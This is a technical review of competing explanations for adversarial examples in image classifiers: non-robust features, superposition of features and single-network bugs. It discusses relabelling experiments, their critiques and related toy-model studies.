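Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image towards it using a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget, and labelled the result as that class. For example, they labelled a photograph of a dog perturbed towards "cat" as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

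They did this for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5, and for Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of 3. Restricted ImageNet merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, because adversarial training on all thousand classes is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Both budgets allow a root-mean-square change of about two steps out of 255 per colour value.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target at random for each image, so the visible content had no relation to the new label. In the other, they shifted every class to the next one in the list, so that all dogs were labeled "cat" and all cats were labeled "frog". Here the visible content predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learned from visible shapes would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero on the test.

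| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. But 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes that make up Restricted ImageNet are dogs, so if the test images keep those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58 per cent. Fixed relabelling does not encourage this, since the dogs in the training set are labelled "cat". Still, the score of 64.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet is less impressive than its distance from 11 per cent suggests. CIFAR-10 gives the clearer result because its classes are equally large.

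The fixed relabelling also shows that the new network relied more on the added patterns than on the visible shapes. Both predicted its training labels, so it could have used either. On CIFAR-10, it gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of test images and the shifted label, which the visible shapes would suggest, for only 16.2 per cent.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network to generate the perturbations. A small perturbation rarely changes such a network's label, so it adds little that predicts the target class. With fixed relabelling, the new network was right on only 5.8 per cent of test images and gave the shifted label for 65.5 per cent. It had learned the visible shapes with the wrong labels. So the standard network's perturbations must have contained something that helped to classify ordinary images and that the adversarially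 trained network's perturbations lacked.

The patterns don't seem to be quirks of one test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, accuracy was 55 per cent after random relabelling and 44 per cent after fixed relabelling. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), and the new networks could again classify ordinary images.

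### Faint visible cues and copied networks

With random targets, a robust feature can still weakly predict the new labels in the correct direction, a weakness that the fixed version avoids. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with the attacker able to change it by at most 0.1. After an attack towards "cat", cats score 1.1 and dogs −0.9. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so their average is 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. With fixed relabelling, every image labelled "cat" is a dog and scores −0.9, so the feature still points in the wrong direction.

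Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features leak into the relabelled training data on CIFAR-10. He took ten provably robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. After random relabelling, it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so part of the 63.3 per cent in the original experiment may come from robust features. The 23.5 per cent figure is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features could leak as well. After fixed relabelling, the classifier scored 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the original accuracy in that version.

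A second objection concerns the network that produced the perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1 per cent test accuracy. He used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, unperturbed and with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these images alone reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on those pictures and labels classified real digits with 91 per cent accuracy.

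Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how it classifies, and a second network trained on them partly reconstructs the first. This can happen without perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to what they claim. Suppose the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass as a frog. The second network learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs because their backgrounds are often green. Copying a feature improves accuracy on new photographs only if the feature is useful. They also cite *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful. Those examples also match the first network's labels,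 so matching labels can't be enough to teach a new network useful features.

Wallace's experiment shows that accuracy after training on wrong labels isn't by itself evidence of hidden patterns, because a network's natural mistakes often have a visible basis, such as the green background. But the reply seems right about the fixed relabelling, where visible content would lead the network away from the correct label and so can't explain the 43.7 per cent.

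### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and scans. They used a convolutional network, 32-by-32-pixel images, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and random targets. After training on the perturbed images, the new network scored 59.24 per cent on ordinary tissue slides, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 81.62 per cent on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores are averages over classes, so a common class can't inflate them. Some leakage is possible because the targets were random.

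Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks lose without non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks, which rely mainly on robust features, scored between 2 and 12 percentage points lower than ordinary networks on unaltered images. On tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.55 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.08. The adversarially trained networks did better when the researchers corrupted the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes. On the corrupted slides, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78 per cent and the ordinary one 24.89.

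This fits the definition well, because the features help on images like those in the training set and fail when the fine detail changes, even when the change isn't meant to cause harm. It also shows that the effect isn't limited to photographs of animals and vehicles, although the images were small and all the networks were convolutional.

### Why the new label looks unrelated

People judge how alike two pictures are by robust features such as outline, parts and colour, which a small perturbation can't change much. A network adds up robust and non-robust features, and the perturbation changes the non-robust ones. In the example with the grid of specks, suppose the network gives weight 1 to the shape of the ears and weight 2 to the grid. An ordinary cat picture scores 1 + 2 = 3. After the attack it scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the label becomes "dog" although the ears haven't changed.

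On this account, a beagle image altered so that the network labels it "toaster" has gained patterns that really do go with toasters in photographs. The label seems absurd to people because they see only the beagle, and the features they use differ from those that happen to predict ImageNet labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since they arise from people's particular notion of which changes should not matter.

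The account explains well why a targeted attack can reach almost any class. If the network recognises each class partly by non-robust features, an attacker can add those of any class to any photograph. It explains less well why untargeted attacks mostly end on a class that the network already ranked high. Perhaps an image already contains many of the features of its runner-up class, so the attacker has fewer to change. The relabelling experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers chose every target in advance, and it used nine or ten classes instead of a thousand. The untargeted gradient would also favour probable classes whether or not its directions carried information.

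People may in fact be able to see the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain shapes a person could recognise, and that these shapes partly explain why relabelled images can teach a network the correct classes. If so, the features would go unnoticed only because they are too faint at their normal strength.

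### Can a pattern carry its label to another image?

Universal perturbations come close to being non-robust features that carry their class to any image they are added to. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and recorded all thousand logits for each. To compare the influence of the image with that of the perturbation, they computed how strongly the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part.

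They checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet images. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and in 96 per cent of those cases that image was the one with the higher correlation.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues next constructed a universal perturbation with "sea lion" as its target. When they added it to a photograph, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the photograph's own logits was close to zero. Random noise had a much weaker effect. Even when its standard deviation was a tenth of the full pixel range, the logits of the noisy photograph had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original. The researchers conclude that the universal perturbation contains the dominant features and that the photograph acts like noise on top of it. Based on this, they made targeted universal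 perturbations from unrelated images, without the network's training data, and these worked about as well as perturbations made with it.

Perturbations made for a single image behaved differently. When the researchers used PGD to attack the same photograph, again towards "sea lion", the label changed, but the logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, much as the logits for random noise would. They infer that such a perturbation forms features only together with its image. The panda that became a "gibbon" fits this, since the network classified the perturbation alone as "nematode". The main analysis uses one photograph and one target class, though a supplement covers others. The universal pattern is also strong partly because of how it is made, since a pattern that has to work on many pictures can't depend on the details of any of them.

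The relabelling experiment used perturbations of the second type, one for each image, so there is some tension between the two papers. The test may explain part of it, because a perturbation without an image is unlike the network's training data, and the resulting logits may be a poor guide to the perturbation's effect when added to an image. A new network that trains on thousands of perturbed images can also learn a regularity that is too weak to dominate any one of them.

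Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-robust features in unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, they ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one (with an ℓ2 budget of 1) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

| Network with the correct label | Images | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14 |
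| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.00 |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.28 |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57 |

In the second row, the standard network succeeds on 10 per cent of the images where the robust one fails, as one would expect if non-robust features are useful. The third row is less expected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to natural jammers, which are non-robust patterns that happen to point to a wrong class. However, two standard networks trained separately would also disagree on some images, so only disagreement beyond that level is evidence about non-robust features.

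To test the explanation, they removed high spatial frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail, and ran the standard network again. It now labelled 31.8 per cent of the jammed images correctly, and it was still right on 85.1 per cent of the images that both networks had originally labelled correctly. With a stronger filter, its accuracy on the images that only it had originally labelled correctly fell from 100 to 23.7 per cent, so those correct answers depended heavily on fine detail.

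The 31.8 per cent is harder to interpret because the standard network, by construction, starts with every jammed image wrong, so almost any change to the images can only improve its score. It may have only narrowly misclassified many of them. When the researchers cropped 2 per cent from the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 images, about a third, left the jammed group and 873 new ones entered it. Some of the 738 left because the robust network now failed on them, so that third isn't directly comparable with the 31.8 per cent. But the two figures are close enough to suggest that a slight disturbance of any kind might correct many of these errors.

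The most informative test of whether the misleading pattern carries its own label is to transplant it into another image. The researchers combined the fine detail of an adversarial image with the coarse content of an image that both networks classified correctly. If the pattern carried its label, the standard network should often have given the hybrid the adversarial image's wrong label. It did so for 0.17 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 0.1 per cent expected from picking one of the thousand classes at random. When they separated and recombined the parts of a single adversarial image, it kept its wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time, so the procedure itself does not explain the low rate.

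These patterns therefore do not work when moved to another photograph. That rules out the simplest version of the feature view, but it is compatible with the definition of a feature as a function of the whole image. For example, a feature might measure whether the fine texture just inside an object's outline is lighter than the texture just outside it. This rule could predict the class in every photograph, but the pixel changes that reverse it would depend on where the outline runs. In another photograph, the same changes would miss the outline and have no effect. A shared rule of this kind, which a new network can learn from many examples, is enough to explain the relabelling experiment without a shared pattern of pixels.

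It is also harder to change a label with the transplant than with an attack. The transplant puts only the fine detail of the jammed image into a picture that is easy to classify, leaving behind coarse content that may have contributed to the error. The standard network's average confidence on jammed images was only about 0.52, so the misleading evidence was often weak even before the transplant. An attacker makes that evidence as strong as the perturbation budget allows, and some patterns made this way, called universal perturbations, work on many images.

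Which images are jammed depends a good deal on the network. The overlap between two architectures' jammed groups, measured as the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either, was usually below 0.15. One might expect more overlap if the misleading patterns were simply present in the photographs. But the low overlap is only weak evidence that the patterns differ, because small differences between networks decide the label for near misses.

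### Do other ways of training find the same patterns?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that a network trained on labels can predict them from non-robust features, but deny that this makes the features real. If someone stamped a meaningless mark on every training picture of a class, a network would learn to use the mark, but nobody would call it a property of the class. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in some way other than training on labels.

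They tried three training methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match differently altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each type of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and measured its accuracy.

For the training images they used another construction from Ilyas and colleagues. It starts from an unrelated image and adjusts it until its activations $g$ in a network's second-to-last layer match those of a labelled image $x$:

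$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The result $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. If $g$ comes from a standard network, $x_r$ still looks like the unrelated starting image, so only non-robust features connect it to the label. If $g$ comes from a robust network, $x_r$ looks like $x$. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 87.7 per cent accuracy on the standard test with images made using the standard network, and 85.4 per cent with images made using the robust one.

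Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images, so a score of 1 means no loss. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four ways of training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features reached 0.645 when the network trained on labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all trained on labels, but poorly between networks that had trained in different ways, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

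Engstrom and colleagues partly anticipated the objection in 2019. They wrote that they did not think adversarial examples resulted purely from the data set, and that some architectures might be able to learn features that others miss. The same could be true of training methods. Their definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label on ordinary images, and Li and colleagues' supervised results confirm that non-robust features meet this requirement.

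The test's design also makes faint patterns harder to pick up. In the non-robust training images, the visible content has no systematic relation to the label. Training without labels does little to encourage features for anything except that content, since a faint texture contributes almost nothing to filling in a patch or removing noise. Contrastive learning even trains the network to ignore differences between altered copies of an image, which could include much of the fine detail. The linear classifier must then predict the label from features that mostly describe the wrong object. A low score shows that these methods don't pick up the patterns under these conditions, but the patterns could still carry information about the class.

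Li and colleagues have a strong case against the broader claim that non-robust features are available in the data to any learner. The way a network is trained evidently has a large influence on which of these features it uses. This matters less for the wrong labels that ResNet and DenseNet classifiers give, because those networks train on ImageNet's labels, the setting in which the features are useful.

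Their criticism of the robust images weakens the original case more. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, it still classified 48 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 4 per cent for a network trained on the original images. They took this as evidence that vulnerability comes from non-robust features in the data. Li and colleagues tested such networks with AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best accuracy they report for a network trained on labels is about 12 per cent, and networks trained in other ways did worse. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent accuracy at 8/255, while one trained normally on the robust images kept 2.0 per cent. Crawford and colleagues conclude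 that these images still contain non-robust features, while Li and colleagues conclude that part of the vulnerability comes from the networks themselves.

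## The view that features interfere inside the network

Li and colleagues concluded that part of a network's vulnerability comes from the network itself. One proposed source is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can then raise the score of one class by slightly changing many features unrelated to that class.

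### More features than dimensions

A layer with $m$ outputs turns an image into a point in $m$-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature the layer represents, such as a floppy ear or a curved metal edge, has its own direction in that space. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and its direction is the unit-length vector $v_i$, the layer's output is

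$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

To read off feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. If all the directions are at right angles, there is no interference, but $m$ dimensions have room for only $m$ such directions. Far more directions fit if they only need to be almost at right angles. In 512 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 0.04, where 1 means they are identical.

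Small overlaps do little harm if the features are sparse (each is absent from most images), because most of the $a_i$ are then zero. The network can also subtract a small constant from each readout and set negative results to zero, which removes weak interference.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, with their directions at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. A linear network never kept more features than it had dimensions.

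### How slight activations add up

Suppose 200 features unrelated to toasters each overlap with the "toaster" direction by 0.05, and the network subtracts 0.3 from the toaster readout before replacing negative values with zero. An ordinary photograph contains five of these features at strength 1. They contribute 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so the toaster score is zero.

An attacker now raises all 200 features by only 0.05. Each contributes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the readout, and together they add 0.5. The readout rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the toaster score rises from 0 to 0.45, although the toaster feature is still absent. Raising the toaster feature by 0.05 instead would have added only 0.05 to the readout.

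The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels, and the result again depends on the norm. If the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.05, the unrelated features contribute ten times as much as the toaster feature. If the limit is instead on the ℓ2 length of all the changes together, the best attack puts much of the change into the toaster feature, and the overlaps make it only about 22 per cent stronger. A real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far a pixel change of a given size can move each feature.

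### Superposition and vulnerability in toy networks

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the effect is visible in the weights. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …). The small entries are a by-product of the overlap between features, and an attacker can use all of them to change the first output.

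Vulnerability to perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlike in an account based on overfitting, more training data wouldn't necessarily help, because overlapping directions can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other compelling theories don't require it.

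Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were. Vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where features form pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

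Gorton and Lewis also tested the effect in the reverse direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of feature directions are easier to attack than others with the same number of features.

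### Predicting the perturbation from the geometry

If the arrangement matters, it should be possible to calculate the best perturbation from it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) calculated it for an artificial task in which each class has its own group of input values and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest total. This rule let them recompute the correct label after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label did not.

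Their network maps the input linearly to $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then scores each of $k$ classes by projecting $h$ onto a class direction $w_c$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of a target class $t$ over the source class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta$. For a fixed ℓ2 length, this change is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The trained networks mapped the inputs for each class $i$ to roughly the same direction $w_i$ that they later used to score that class. The best attack therefore changes the inputs for each class in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, even if the class is neither the source $s$ nor the target $t$.

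In two dimensions, let the source direction $w_s$ be (1, 0) and the target direction $w_t$ be (0, 1). The attack then lowers the source's inputs by 1 unit and raises the target's by 1. If a third class has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, its overlap with $w_t - w_s$ is zero and the attack leaves its inputs alone. If its direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the overlap is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the attack lowers its inputs by 1.41 units, a larger change than for the source or the target. This change would look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the geometry.

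The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those given by the formula. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions it was zero.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the margin, so PGD should follow it whether or not the class directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), likewise notes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

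As a control, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attacker could change the network's answer only by changing which class really had the largest total. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
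|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Accuracy is below 100 per cent even with one class per dimension, perhaps because plain accuracy counts errors that the strict definition of a successful attack excludes. Some of the decline with more classes would probably occur even without overlap, because the correct class has more competitors and a smaller lead.

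In a third control, Stevinson and colleagues kept both numbers fixed and forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. Together, the controls are good evidence that overlap is enough to produce adversarial examples in a small network that otherwise does its task well.

The same geometry offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' feature directions differ only by a rotation, the overlaps between features are the same in both, so the same perturbation is optimal for both. Whether separately trained networks learn such similar arrangements depends on which inputs tend to occur together in the training data. With independent inputs, the arrangements varied and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the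 correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class logits. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the geometry of this layer predicts an effect of $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ on the logit of every other class $c$. They compared this prediction with the actual perturbation's effect on each logit, which they calculated from the logit's gradient with respect to the pixels. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack has to change those.

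In one example, an attack changed the label of a truck image to "car". Although the attack did not target any other classes, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions.

The table gives averages for networks with different widths of the inserted layer. The attacks had a budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and observed effects | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
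|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

As the layer widens and the overlap shrinks, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16, as the theory predicts. But some of the agreement in the narrowest layer follows from the setup, because each logit's gradient depends on the same class direction that appears in the prediction, and in two dimensions there are few ways to move from one class to another.

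The last column is a bigger problem for the view. In the artificial task, attacks stopped working once the class directions were at right angles. Here, reducing the mean overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 hardly affected accuracy under attack. The network with the widest layer kept about 15 per cent of its correct answers under attack, compared with 20 per cent for the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to rule out a different explanation, that a narrow layer simply makes a network fragile. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That argument is sound, but the same results also suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main reason why the attacks succeed. Overlap seems to influence which other classes an attack disturbs.

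The pattern also appears in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but it is weaker with more classes. As the layer widened, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and from 0.38 to 0.15 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

### Which wrong labels interference would produce

The class directions in these networks follow visual similarity, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to most other classes, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar patterns. Stevinson and colleagues think the pattern reflects which classes the network confuses. A transformer they had started from ImageNet-trained weights classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were nearly evenly spaced, and their order varied between training runs.

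If similar classes have features that overlap more, the overlaps are closely related to the network's ranking of classes. An untargeted attack on a beagle would then tend to end on another hound whether the overlaps or the ranking determined the wrong label, so the many attacks that end on the runner-up class are not specific evidence for interference.

The view is more helpful for explaining unrelated labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like noise because the features they change have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. If so, a perturbed photograph of a beagle could be labelled "toaster" without containing even a faint pattern associated with toasters in photographs, whereas on the non-robust-feature view it would contain one.

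This view makes it harder to explain the relabelling experiment, in which networks trained only on perturbed images with wrong labels went on to classify ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this. Stevinson and colleagues offer a compromise in which the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction interferes with the decision between two classes.

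### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Nobody knows all the features in an ordinary ImageNet network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts a layer's output into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the output from that list. Ideally, each number in the list corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s, one ordinary and the others adversarially trained with increasing ℓ2 budgets. When allowed the same number of nonzero entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate into its parts, and they write that they can't think of another cause.

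One possible cause is that a robust network discards much of an image's fine detail. Its activations might then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, regardless of how its features are arranged. Shi and colleagues also point to untested confounds in this measure.

If attacks exploit interference, they should activate many features at once. In the last stage of the network, the autoencoder used an average of 126 entries for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. The increase fits the theory, but an autoencoder might also need more entries for any activations unlike those it was trained on. One-step FGSM raised the number only to 128, yet it also usually changes the label an ordinary ImageNet network assigns, so a wrong label evidently doesn't require a large increase.

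Measurements by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point the other way. They also trained sparse autoencoders, and from each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation they calculated an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Two entries with equal shares count as 2 features, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this feature count by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Across other small networks and data sets, adversarial training tended to raise the count when the task was easy for the size of the network and lower it when the task was hard.

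By this measure, more features at a fixed width means more superposition, yet the networks had become more robust. That contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It doesn't directly contradict the ImageNet result, because a thousand classes may be a hard task for a ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and works better for comparisons than for absolute counts.

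Even where adversarial training reduces superposition, the reduction might not be what makes the network robust. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks on 30 strong features, which represented robust features, and 70 weak ones, which were 30 times smaller and represented non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

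Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the layer has fewer features to fit and they overlap less. The set-up favours this result, because the network only had to reconstruct its input, and dropping such small features adds little to the error. Still, superposition could plausibly fall as a side effect of losing fragile features. The two views would then be partly compatible, since one concerns the patterns in the data and the other concerns how the network stores them.

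### A thousand classes in the last layer

ImageNet networks compute 1,000 class scores from the numbers left after the final averaging step. ResNet-18 has only 512 of these numbers, so its class directions can't all be at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues cite this network as a clear case of superposition. DenseNet-121 has 1,024 and ResNet-50 has 2,048, enough for 1,000 directions at right angles. Attacks on these two networks still succeed nearly every time, so having fewer numbers than classes can't be why they are vulnerable.

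Even in ResNet-18, fitting 1,000 class directions into 512 dimensions requires little overlap. If the directions have unit length and are spread as evenly as possible, their root-mean-square overlap is about 0.03. In a toy network with one input per class, that would make an ℓ2 attack on a single class score about 1.4 times as strong as it would be with no overlap. A trained network may have much more overlap than this minimum, but a shortage of dimensions would not explain the excess.

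Stevinson and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the activations actually vary. Training often leaves many of a layer's dimensions almost unused. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without the narrow layer, which left 384 dimensions for ten classes. As they strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the number of directions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and observed effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

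So a wide layer can behave like a narrow one, and ResNet-50 might use fewer than 1,000 of its 2,048 dimensions. But Stevinson and colleagues don't report the effective dimension of an ImageNet ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. At the weakest weight decay they tested, the transformer used more directions than it had classes, and the correlation was no higher than in the ten-dimensional layer.

Earlier layers represent features other than classes, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. They may represent far more features than they have dimensions, and small errors from interference could build up from layer to layer. This is probably the most promising form of the view for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but also the hardest to test, because the features of earlier layers have to be estimated, while the class directions are known exactly from the last layer's weights.

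Experiments have shown that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in small, controlled networks, but not that it is necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Gorton and Lewis could change the robustness of a ResNet-18 and look for an effect on superposition, but they had no way to do the reverse. No one has yet changed the amount of superposition in a full ImageNet network and measured the effect on its robustness.

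## The view that perturbations exploit flaws of a single network

While the superposition view holds that attacks work through features the network learned from photographs, many adversarial examples may instead exploit accidents of one training run. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug, because it changes the network's label without adding or removing any pattern that predicts a class. If a bug changes the label of a beagle photograph from "beagle" to "toaster", the new label carries no information about toasters or about ImageNet. The same architecture trained again from different starting weights would probably still label the perturbed photograph "beagle".

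There is good reason to expect bugs, because a network is trained and tested only on photographs, which fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. Its behavior just outside that part affects neither its training loss nor its test accuracy, so nothing corrects errors there.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, gave this idea a geometric form. Suppose two classes differ along a main direction in pixel space, in which images vary with a standard deviation of 1. In some other direction, the flat one, images hardly vary at all, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A boundary at right angles to the main direction separates the classes well. Now tilt it by an angle θ, so that it leans towards the images. An image that was 1 unit from the boundary is now only cos θ away, but few images change sides because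 they are so thin in the flat direction. If both directions follow a normal distribution, the share of labels that change is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(0.001 \tan\theta)$$

At 81 degrees, 0.2 per cent of the labels have changed and the distance has fallen to 0.16. At 89 degrees, 1.8 per cent have changed and the distance is 0.017. At that angle, the shortest path across the boundary runs almost entirely along the flat direction, so the perturbation is a pattern that barely appears in photographs and resembles neither class.

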